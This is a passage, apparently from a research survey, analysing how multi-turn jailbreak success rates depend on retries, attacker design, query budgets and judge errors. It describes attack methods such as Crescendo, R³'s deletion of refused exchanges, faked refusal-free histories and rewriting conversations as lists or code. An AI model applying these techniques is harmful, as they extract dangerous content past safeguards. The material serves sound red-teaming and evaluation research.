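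Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, showed that repetition alone can produce harmful replies. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, without any jailbreak technique. With one reply per request, the model complied with none. With 100 replies per request, a judge model found at least one harmful reply for half of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%. If all the requests were equally difficult, a 0.7% chance of a harmful reply on each try would be enough to reach 50%. A test with one reply per request would usually miss a chance that small.

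The formula can also explain some results that look like evidence that conversation matters. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time against RR, a defended version of Llama 3 8B. RR's developers had reported an average of 3.8% for single-turn attacks. The researchers conclude that the defence doesn't carry over well to conversations. But each Crescendo attack could use up to ten turns and ten backtracks, and 20 independent tries with a 3.8% chance each would produce at least one success 54% of the time. The close match is a coincidence, because the two figures come from different requests and judges, but extra tries alone could produce a gap of this size.

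*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) describes an attack that simply resends a request with random variations until one works. The researchers found no significant relationship between the variations that worked and the content of the request. When they showed the target models lists of successful and failed versions, the models could not identify what distinguished them. Both findings are what one would expect if success were mostly luck.

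### When some behaviours are harder than others

Real test sets mix easy and hard behaviours, which affects the hazard, meaning the success rate among behaviours still unbroken. Suppose each try has a 50% chance of success on half of the behaviours and a 5% chance on the other half. The hazard falls quickly, even though these chances never change.

| Try | Easy behaviours, as a share of those still unbroken | Hazard | Broken so far |
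|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 34% | 20.5% | 42% |
| 3 | 22% | 14.8% | 51% |
| 5 | 7% | 8.2% | 60% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 5.1% | 70% |

The hazard at the second try is (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.475 × 0.05) ÷ 0.725, or about 0.205. It is lower than at the first try only because half of the easy behaviours were already elicited on that try. Someone who saw only the hazard column might wrongly conclude that the target was becoming more resistant.

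Extra tries also help less when behaviours differ in difficulty. If every behaviour had a 27.5% chance of being broken on each try, ten tries would break 96% of them, compared with 70% here. Feng and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they ran their trained attacker ten times on each of 159 HarmBench behaviours. Against GPT-5.4, a single conversation succeeded on 53.5% of the behaviours, and at least one of ten succeeded on 91.8%. If the behaviours had been equally difficult, ten conversations would have broken more than 99.9% of them, but all ten failed on 13 behaviours. *Escaping Alignment* similarly attributes the slow rise of success rates in repeated single-prompt attacks to averaging over prompts with very different chances of success.

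We can test the objection because, for a given success rate on the first try, independent tries do best when all behaviours are equally difficult. The simple formula assumes equal difficulty, so it gives the highest success rate that independent tries could reach. The five-turn attack by Reddy and colleagues came close to that rate, even though their requests surely varied in difficulty. Later messages were therefore probably better than the first, though we can't tell why from the success rates.

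### Conversations rewritten as single prompts

If the exchange of messages matters, an attack should succeed less often when the attacker has to put everything in one message. Ha, Kim and colleagues tested this in *One-Shot is Enough* (2025), using 537 successful attack conversations that professional testers had produced in 2024. They removed the model's replies and arranged the attacker's messages as a bulleted list, a numbered list or a list inside a short Python program. In each version, they told the model to answer the items in order. The table gives the attack success rates.

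| Target | Conversation | Bullets | Numbers | Python | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 81.4% | 68.2% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% | 59.2% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 88.8% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 88.5% | 83.2% | 87.3% | 88.6% | 95.5% |

Ha and colleagues emphasise the last column, where single prompts beat conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points. In that column, single prompts get three tries and the conversation gets one, so it has the same problem the objection describes. In the 12 one-to-one comparisons, the single prompt did better in six and worse in six. In ten of the 12, a smaller share of the single prompt's replies received the judge's maximum harm score.

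The Python version provides stronger evidence for single prompts. On two further collections of multi-turn attacks, it beat the conversation against all four models, by 3.4 to 12.3 points. But code itself disguises a request, so some of the gain may come from the format.

The conversations were also at a disadvantage. The testers had adapted their messages to a different model's replies. Ha and colleagues replayed those messages unchanged and scored only the last reply of each conversation, whereas the reply to a single prompt contained the answers to every item on the list.

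The results show that an attacker can often succeed without exchanging messages, but context may still matter, because a model answers a list in order and each answer becomes part of the text that shapes the next. If the museum visitor put her questions in a list, the chatbot could describe a tall grey bird under one item and fill in the blank on the worksheet under a later one. Testers had also spent hours finding the conversations that the single prompts depended on, so the results don't show that an attacker could have found the same wording without a conversation.

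Ha and colleagues conclude that some tactics need a conversation, particularly telling the model to continue after a refusal and inventing a moral dilemma. This is plausible, since a model can't continue from a refusal it hasn't given, but the evidence is very weak. Of the 18 cases with an instruction to continue after a refusal, one went from a high harm score to zero when rewritten, while two went from zero to a high score. Of the 77 cases with a moral dilemma, four became ineffective when rewritten and 13 became effective.

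### The same number of tries, with and without memory

*Reject, Remember, Retry* answers the objection by giving every attack the same query limit. Its attack, R³, and three earlier multi-turn attacks could each send the target at most 20 messages per run, including any they later deleted. A judge scores each reply's risk from 0 to 100. If a reply doesn't beat the best score so far, R³ deletes the exchange from the target's history but keeps a note of what failed and why.

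On 90 HarmBench behaviours, one run of R³ succeeded against GPT-4o 24.4% of the time. The best earlier attack reached 15.6% in five runs, with up to 100 messages. One run of R³ also beat five runs of any earlier attack against GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3 70B, but not against Llama 3 8B or the two Claude models. Extra tries alone can't explain R³'s wins, since it had a fifth as many runs. But all these attacks use conversations, so the result shows that some conversational attacks are more effective per run than others. It doesn't establish that conversations beat single prompts.

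R³ relies heavily on retries. It rejected about half of all its turns, and only 15% to 21% of rejections led directly to a turn it accepted. The researchers describe the method as limited rejection sampling with memory, conceding part of the objection. To find out what the memory contributes, they tested versions of the attack with different parts removed. Each version had the same message limit. The table gives the share of behaviours on which at least one of five runs succeeded.

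| Version | Are failed exchanges deleted from the target's history? | Does the attacker remember them? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full R³ | Yes | Yes, in a summary | 51.1% |
| No summary, but reasons for failure | Yes | Yes, from the judge's explanation | 48.3% |
| No memory of failures | Yes | No | 36.1% |
| No deletion | No | Yes, in a summary | 35.6% |

Memory raised the success rate by 15 points, from 36.1% to 51.1%, with the same number of tries. (The researchers give the increase as 20 points in their discussion, which doesn't match these figures.) If the tries were independent, remembering the failures would make no difference, so the result counts against the simplest version of the objection.

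An attacker's success after learning from refusals doesn't show that the conversation had any effect on the target, because an attacker can learn from refusals without holding a conversation. PAIR, a single-prompt attack, rewrites its prompt after reading each reply, but the target sees each new version without the earlier exchanges. The researchers themselves compare R³'s use of feedback to PAIR's.

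The version without deletion is better evidence that the target's context matters. Its attacker had the same memory and number of messages as full R³, but failed exchanges stayed in the target's history, and the success rate was 15.5 points lower. This suggests that a target's earlier refusals make it more likely to refuse again.

Both differences are uncertain. Each percentage is an equally weighted average of two small tests, one with 15 behaviours on Llama 3 8B and the other with 90 on GPT-4o, so a single behaviour in the smaller test moves the average by more than three points. If the versions were independent samples, the margin of error on a 15-point difference would be about 19 points, but it should be narrower because each version was tested on the same behaviours. All six target models date from 2024. The researchers leave a comparison with repeated single prompts to future work.

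### The same request after a different history

Kumarappan and Mujoo ran a more direct test, keeping the final request the same and changing only what came before it. Adding four earlier exchanges, with no retries, raised GPT-4o Mini's compliance with requests about illegal activities from 0.7% to 33.5%. If the requests were equally difficult, repetition alone would take about 58 independent tries to reach that rate, so the conversation itself clearly mattered for that model and subject.

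Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, altered the conversation history in more ways. Their attack, STAR, softens the wording of a request, gives the conversation an expert persona, and lets another model write each message after reading the replies. The target complied less often with the same final request when they reordered the earlier scenes, shortened them, or inserted a refusal, especially one late in the conversation. Keeping only the last two scenes worked less well than keeping only the last one, so more context does not always help the attacker.

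Chance alone can't explain why order would matter, but the measured effects may be too large. If the researchers started from histories that had already worked, almost any change could lower the success rate, because some of those histories would have succeeded by luck. Rerunning the histories unchanged would show how much the rate falls by chance.

Li and colleagues also removed the history completely, which turned the conversation into a series of single prompts. This is close to the comparison the objection calls for. STAR's success rate against Llama 3 8B fell by 25.5%, the largest drop from removing any part of the attack. The full attack had succeeded on 94% of the behaviours in this test set, so repeated single prompts still succeeded on about 70%. The history therefore helped this attack, but most of its success didn't depend on it.

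Removing STAR's retries lowered the success rate by 19.7%. It also left refusals in the conversation history, so the drop reflects both the loss of extra tries and the effect of those refusals on later replies.

STAR also replaces refusals in the conversation history with harmless replies that the model never gave. A visitor to a chat website can't do this, but someone who uses a model through a programming interface can, because their own software sends the history with each message.

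### What changes inside the model

Researchers can also look for the effect of context in a model's internal activity. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* does this with two versions of Llama 3 8B. For each version, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless replies to single prompts, using only the model's internal activity. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate on new single-prompt examples. The researchers then took five successful Crescendo conversations and gave both versions the same harmful final reply after different numbers of earlier turns.

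As the researchers included more of the conversation, the classifiers generally labelled less of the final reply as harmful. The largest drop usually came with the first added turn. The reply was the same each time, so random variation in the model's answers can't explain the difference.

The researchers then pasted the whole earlier conversation, including the model's replies, into one user message. The classifiers' results hardly changed, and the attack generally still worked. This fits Ha and colleagues' finding that separate turns are often unnecessary, and suggests that the earlier text matters more than the chat format. An attacker must still either hold the conversation first to get the model's replies or write them.

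Blocking the influence of the model's own earlier replies made the final reply look more harmful to the classifiers in some conversations but had little effect in others. The usual explanation for Crescendo, that a model follows its own previous text, may therefore be incomplete. The researchers acknowledge that the classifiers could also be responding to a difference between long conversations and single prompts that is unrelated to harm.

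Li and colleagues measured a pattern of internal activity that earlier research had linked to refusal. In Llama 3 8B, its strength was 2.35 for the original request, 0.13 after STAR's first turn, 0.08 after the second and about −0.01 after the third. About 94% of this decline happened at the first turn, although they describe it as steady over the conversation. The first turn introduced the persona and the softer wording, so most of the change could come from how the attacker presented the request, before a conversation had developed.

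### Comparing conversations with repeated single prompts

Tests that directly compare conversations with single prompts have found modest or uneven advantages for conversations. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained one attacker to use up to three turns and another to send a single message with a larger token allowance. On the hardest tasks, their peak success rates were 77.4% and 73.1%, respectively. If an attacker had three independent tries, each with a 73.1% chance of success, at least one would succeed 98% of the time. The extra turns helped little, either as conversation or as extra tries, because the three-turn attacker mostly failed on the same tasks as the single-message attacker.

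*APort Vault* (2026), a test of agents that authorise payments, replayed each attack as a single prompt and as a conversation. It counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the payment steps, so the results didn't depend on a judge's opinion. Conversations succeeded more often, but at three of the test's levels almost all of the difference came from one family of attacks in one group of submissions. Averaging across families would have made the agents seem generally vulnerable to conversation.

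A fair control repeats the unmodified request as often as the attack may query the target, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend. Zhang and colleagues warn that one attack may beat another simply because it has a larger search budget. The repeated tries must also differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test in which 100 tries were nearly identical because the attack sent the same text each time and the researchers had turned off the target's randomness. Such a control would make repetition look useless and conversation look better than it is. The researchers recommend counting the target's distinct replies.

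An attacker who only repeats one request can't learn from the replies. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) uses a stronger control, giving PAIR five attempts to match the five-turn limit of the multi-turn attacks. A third group that repeats the same request five times would separate the possible causes. If all three were tested on the same behaviours, PAIR's lead over plain repetition would show the value of rewriting the prompt and learning from replies. A multi-turn attack's lead over PAIR would come closer to showing the value of the conversation, provided the attackers were equally skilled.

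## How far do the results depend on the attacker, the budget and the judge?

Changing the attacker, the budget or the judge can move a success rate by tens of percentage points and change which attack or model looks strongest. The best evidence comes from MT-JailBench, in which Zhang and colleagues rebuilt five published attacks from the same five kinds of component and compared them on 159 HarmBench behaviours. One sets the strategy, one writes the messages, one rewrites failed messages, one judges the replies, and one, called flow control, decides whether to continue, retry, start again or stop.

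The five attacks were Crescendo, foot-in-the-door, X-Teaming, Chain of Attack and ActorBreaker. Chain of Attack plans messages that move closer in meaning to the harmful goal, and ActorBreaker approaches the goal through related subjects. One model, Qwen2.5 32B, wrote the messages for all five.

### A smaller budget and stricter judges

Each attack first ran with its own judge, a budget of up to 50 messages to the target, and retries and fresh starts based on its original paper. Zhang and colleagues then cut the budget to ten messages, with at most three retries per turn and no fresh starts. Separately, they rescored the first runs, counting a success only if three judges accepted it. Finally, they combined the two restrictions. Conversations had at most five turns throughout. The table gives the attack success rates for two of the four targets.

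| Target | Attack | Larger budget, own judge | Smaller budget, own judge | Larger budget, three judges | Smaller budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5 | Foot-in-the-door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5 | X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5 | ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5 | Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
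| GPT-4o | Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| GPT-4o | X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o | Foot-in-the-door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| GPT-4o | Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4o | ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

The smaller budget hurt the attacks that relied on starting again or backtracking. X-Teaming was left with only one of its ten plans, and ActorBreaker with one of its five starting points. Crescendo's success rate hardly changed against GPT-5 and rose by five points against GPT-4o. An attack that stops when it succeeds shouldn't do better with fewer messages, so the rise is probably due to chance, and other differences of about five points may be too.

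Stricter judging had the largest effect on foot-in-the-door, whose success rate against GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6%. The foot-in-the-door and Chain of Attack judges both give yes-or-no verdicts. The third judge, which was the strictest, scores replies from 1 to 5. The judges disagree partly because they define success differently. For example, the instructions for the Chain of Attack judge include a sample reply that opens with a refusal, then helps and adds a warning, and classify it as a jailbreak.

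With both restrictions in place, the ranking of the attacks changes. Against GPT-5, Crescendo rises from last place to second, and foot-in-the-door falls from second place to last. The restrictions also widen the gap between the targets. With the larger budget and its own judge, Chain of Attack succeeded almost as often against GPT-5 (81.1%) as against GPT-4o (92.5%). With the smaller budget and three judges, it succeeded about a quarter as often against GPT-5 (11.3%) as against GPT-4o (44.7%).

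The three-judge rule probably understates how well attacks with lenient judges can do. If foot-in-the-door stopped as soon as its own judge accepted a reply, it never continued towards the fuller answer that the other judges required. With a stricter judge of its own, it would have continued and might have succeeded on more than 17.6% of the behaviours. The three judges were also all GPT-4o with different instructions, so they may make the same errors. When GPT-4o was the target, it was grading its own replies.

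### How the attacker changes the ranking of models

Zhang and colleagues started from Crescendo and replaced one component at a time with the equivalent from another attack. The component that writes the messages made the most difference. The two strongest attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, both write each message after reading the target's replies. CrescendoX, a new attack that combines Crescendo's message writing with X-Teaming's rewriting and flow control, beat both of them on 19 of 21 targets.

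The same experiment shows that two attacks can rank models in opposite orders. Crescendo succeeded more often against Gemini 3 Pro (62.9%) than against Grok 4.1 Fast (49.7%), while X-Teaming succeeded less often against Gemini (40.3%) than against Grok (62.3%). Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, X-Teaming succeeded on only 3.1% of behaviours and Crescendo on 30.8%, so a tester who had only X-Teaming would conclude that Claude resisted nearly everything. All the attacks had the same limits on turns and messages, so an equal budget does not remove the effect of the attacker. R³'s lead over earlier attacks also suggested this.

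An attacker model may also refuse to attack. In early trials by Owiredu-Ashley, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attack messages. A test that ignored such refusals would overstate the target's resistance. Owiredu-Ashley instead trained an attacker, whose three refusals left about 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's turns without an attack. A turn count should exclude such turns.

### What a strategy count still measures

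With repeated runs, Crescendo's single strategy eventually broke about as many behaviours as X-Teaming's many plans. Zhang and colleagues ran each attack's message writer up to 15 times on every behaviour, stopping once it was broken. Most of Crescendo's successes came in the first few runs, while X-Teaming's total rose more gradually.

A strategy count may reflect the number of attempts more than the variety of attacks the target can resist. The count also depends on the attacker, since Crescendo would usually succeed earlier than X-Teaming against the same target.

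The count still measures how many complete attempts a particular attacker needed, and it can be used to compare two targets that faced the same attacker with the same budget. The discovery curve is also still valid under the same conditions.

The experiment also does not show that X-Teaming's plans are redundant, because Crescendo's messages are better, which could make up for having only one strategy. Both attacks rely on conversation, so the result may not extend to attacks that disguise the request, such as by reversing its text.

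### When the judge makes mistakes

When a judge scores every reply, the chance of a false success grows with each turn, just as an attacker's chance of success grows with each extra try. If the judge wrongly marks a share *f* of harmless replies as jailbroken, and its errors are independent, the chance of a false success in *n* harmless turns is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If *f* is 5%, ten harmless turns produce a false success 40% of the time. These false successes would come at turn 5.1 on average, which would look like an ordinary result.

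Real errors probably cluster, because a judge that mislabels one reply is likely to mislabel a similar one later in the conversation. Fewer conversations would then be affected. At the extreme, if the judge gave every reply in a conversation the same label, only 5% of harmless conversations would count as jailbreaks.

Judges also miss real jailbreaks, which makes the first success appear later or not at all. If *h* is the chance that a reply is really harmful and *m* is the share of harmful replies that the judge misses, the recorded hazard is

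recorded hazard = h × (1 − m) + (1 − h) × f

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a technical report from the non-profit FAR.AI, states that, measured against human labels, its automated judge marked 2.3% of harmless replies as harmful and missed 23.6% of harmful ones. Suppose this judge scores two models, one with a 20% chance of a harmful reply at each turn and one with a 1% chance. The recorded average time to the first jailbreak would be about 6 turns instead of 5 for the first model, and about 33 instead of 100 for the second, which would therefore look three times easier to break than it is. Even a model that never gave a harmful reply would appear to break after about 43 turns on average.

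The judge's error rates also vary by subject and model. FAR.AI's judge missed 33% of jailbreaks in biology but only 11.4% in cybersecurity. Its false-positive rate was 4.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and below 3% for every other model. If two models are equally safe, the one whose safe replies are more often mistaken for jailbreaks will seem to break sooner.

A small overall error can also be misleading. For the ATTCK-R attack, Rahman and colleagues had two doctoral students label 300 conversation samples, and estimated that their judge had a false-positive rate of 12% and a false-negative rate of 15%. They put the resulting error in the success rate at about 2.5 percentage points. But the false positives and false negatives nearly cancel only when the true success rate is around 44%. If the true rate were 5%, the measured rate would be about 16%.

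Kumarappan and Mujoo's judge did much better, agreeing with human checks 98.0% of the time. They compared replies to a single final message, so errors did not build up over the conversation. Even so, the 2% disagreement matters for Gemini 2.5 Flash, because attack success rates against it were all below 2% in their tests.

Changing the judge can also reverse a comparison between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack for which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. Two newer judges gave success rates that differed by about 30% for two of the models in *MultiBreak*.

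Some of these differences come from how partial answers are scored. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts a reply as a jailbreak if human labellers called it even partially successful. When a model gives a little more of the answer at each turn, this rule will usually record success earlier than one that requires a complete answer.

An attacker that learns from a judge's scores can make the errors worse, because it will find replies that the judge wrongly accepts as well as replies that are harmful. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) describes a correction based on human checks of the accepted replies. If humans confirm a share *p* of them, and the judge accepted *K* replies for a behaviour, the estimated chance of at least one real success is

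1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If humans confirm half of the accepted replies (*p* = 0.5), a behaviour with one accepted reply counts as 0.5 of a success, and a behaviour with three counts as 0.875. An attack that stops at the first accepted reply always has *K* = 1, so the correction multiplies its success rate by *p*. The corrected rate may be too low, because an attack that stopped at a false success might have found a real one later.

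### Using several judges

Requiring several judges to agree reduces false successes but misses more real ones. The table assumes that each judge mistakes 5% of harmless replies for harmful ones and misses 23.6% of harmful replies, and that the judges' errors are independent.

| Rule | False success in ten harmless turns | Harmful replies missed |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 40% | 24% |
| At least two of three | 7% | 14% |
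| All three | 0.1% | 55% |

A majority vote produces fewer false successes than a single judge and misses fewer harmful replies. Requiring all judges to agree nearly eliminates false successes but misses more than half of the harmful replies, so some of the successes that Zhang and colleagues removed may have been real. Either rule would help less if the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

In the ADVERSA experiment, Owiredu-Ashley used the three target models as the judges too. Each judge scored replies from 1, a flat refusal, to 5, a complete and usable answer. A reply counted as a jailbreak if at least two judges gave it 4 or more. All three judges gave each of the four jailbreaks at least 4. They disagreed mostly about whether a reply was a flat refusal or a softer refusal that acknowledged the subject, which doesn't affect the turn at which the first jailbreak is recorded.

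In several other turns, a single judge would have given a different verdict from the panel. Owiredu-Ashley concludes that the panel prevented false positives and false negatives. But no human labelled the replies, so we can't tell whether the panel or the single judge was right. The judges also saw only the latest reply, so they could have missed an answer spread over several turns. Fifteen conversations were too few to show whether the models judged their own replies differently.

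*AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) judged each reply with three small models that debated it and then voted on a checklist. One model graded the reply, another challenged the grade and the third defended it. The main checklist items were whether the answer was complete, contained real values and gave steps that someone could follow. Under a lenient rule, a reply counted as a success if it met at least one of these items, while a stricter rule required all three.

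The researchers paired six models with seven harmful goals and ran the resulting 42 attacks three times. Across the runs, the success rate was 97.6% to 100% under the lenient rule and 66.7% to 78.6% under the strict one. In the run with the widest gap, a third of the attacks counted as successes only because the lenient rule accepted incomplete answers.

The jury was still unreliable after debating. In a pilot with 34 human-labelled replies, it missed one of the 20 harmful ones and wrongly accepted five of the 14 harmless ones (about 36%) as successful attacks. With so few replies, the true rate of wrong acceptance could be anywhere from about 16% to 61%. The attacker normally had three turns to extract the final answer. If the 36% rate applied to the lenient rule and the errors were independent, three harmless replies would produce at least one false success 74% of the time. Human checks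 of judges can also find problems in only one component, as they did with STING's refusal detector.

The turn counts in *AMT-X* are another reason for caution. In one run, the attack succeeded against Mistral Large on all seven goals in an average of 1.3 turns, so at least five of the conversations must have ended at the first turn. But the attack is designed to begin by asking what the model can do, without mentioning the harmful goal. Either the attacker skipped that stage, the count left out some turns, or the jury accepted replies that were not jailbreaks.

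The jury's scores also helped the attacker choose its next move, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker may have exploited the jury's mistakes. Owiredu-Ashley avoided this problem by hiding the judges' scores from the attacker.

### The least effort needed

Even with a perfect judge, a successful attack gives only an upper limit on the effort needed to break a model:

least effort needed ≤ effort used by any attack that works

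If somebody gets the museum chatbot's password in seven messages, the minimum needed is at most seven, and another visitor might need only one. Further testing can lower this upper limit but not raise it. A failed attack doesn't establish a minimum for attackers in general, because it shows only that one attacker failed with one budget.

A single success may also be lucky, so an attack's cost per success is a safer limit than the length of one successful conversation.

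Upper limits can't establish which of two models is harder to break. If the best known attack takes five turns against model A and thirty against model B, an undiscovered attack might still break B in one turn. New attacks can change such results quickly. Crescendo succeeded on 28.3% of behaviours against Qwen 3.5 Flash and X-Teaming on 23.3%, but CrescendoX, which combines parts of both, succeeded on 65.4% against the same model.

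Some models may also be easier to break without a conversation. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, tested a recent Chinese model with requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. It complied with 0.3% of direct requests, but with up to 99.4% when the requests used one fixed method, which an attacker can reuse without any conversation. If a persuasive attacker needed 50 turns to break this model, that count would accurately measure how hard the model is to persuade, but it would be almost useless for judging how hard the model is to misuse.

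FAR.AI's leaderboard measures effort in money and has the same limitation. Its testers combined known jailbreak techniques automatically and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), this cost $58 for Grok 4.5 across all the subjects tested. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their tools would cost more than $14,000.

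The $58 is an upper limit on the cost of an attack, because an attack at that price already exists. The $14,000 applies only to attackers using FAR.AI's tools, and somebody with a better idea might spend much less. FAR.AI warns that a model with no known universal jailbreak may still be insecure. For some models, expert knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold.

### The model and the system around it

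Users normally reach a commercial model through a system that may include monitors, usage limits, and filters on messages and replies. When a filter blocks a reply, the attacker sees something much like a refusal and has to send another message. This raises the turn count even though the model itself is no more resistant.

Zhang and colleagues describe their success rates as measurements of whole systems. Their results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro may include the effects of the companies' filters and monitors, whereas an open-weight model such as Llama 3 has only its own training unless somebody adds a safeguard. Comparing GPT-5 with Llama 3 may therefore mean comparing a model that has external safeguards with one that has none. A developer can separate the effects of the filters from those of the model's training by testing with the filters on and off, and can report the setting along with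 the budget and the judge.

Adding a safeguard doesn't always lower an attack's success rate by much. Zhang and colleagues tested CrescendoX against three safeguards: one that checks the request implied by a reply, one that rewrites replies, and NBF, the filter that tracks where a conversation is heading. Against Llama 3 70B, the success rate was 79.1% to 84.1% with a safeguard, compared with 88.7% in the main test without one. Against GPT-4o, it was 80.4% to 86.2%, compared with 84.3%.

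Limits on conversation length might do more. When Shen and colleagues stopped their attacker before it could present the request as legitimate work, its lenient success rate was 35.7%, compared with 97.6% when it could go on to that stage. They did not test a limit as a defence, and an attacker who knew about one could skip the opening stages, so the benefit would probably be smaller than these figures suggest.

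Account bans make each message riskier. If every attack message had a 2% chance of getting the account banned, the attacker would have an 82% chance of sending ten messages without a ban, but only a 36% chance of sending fifty. Deleting a refused exchange would not help if the company's records still contained it. In most experiments the attacker faces no such risk, so sending fifty messages is not much harder than sending ten. A turn count also leaves out the work of opening a new account after a ban. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no account that could be banned.
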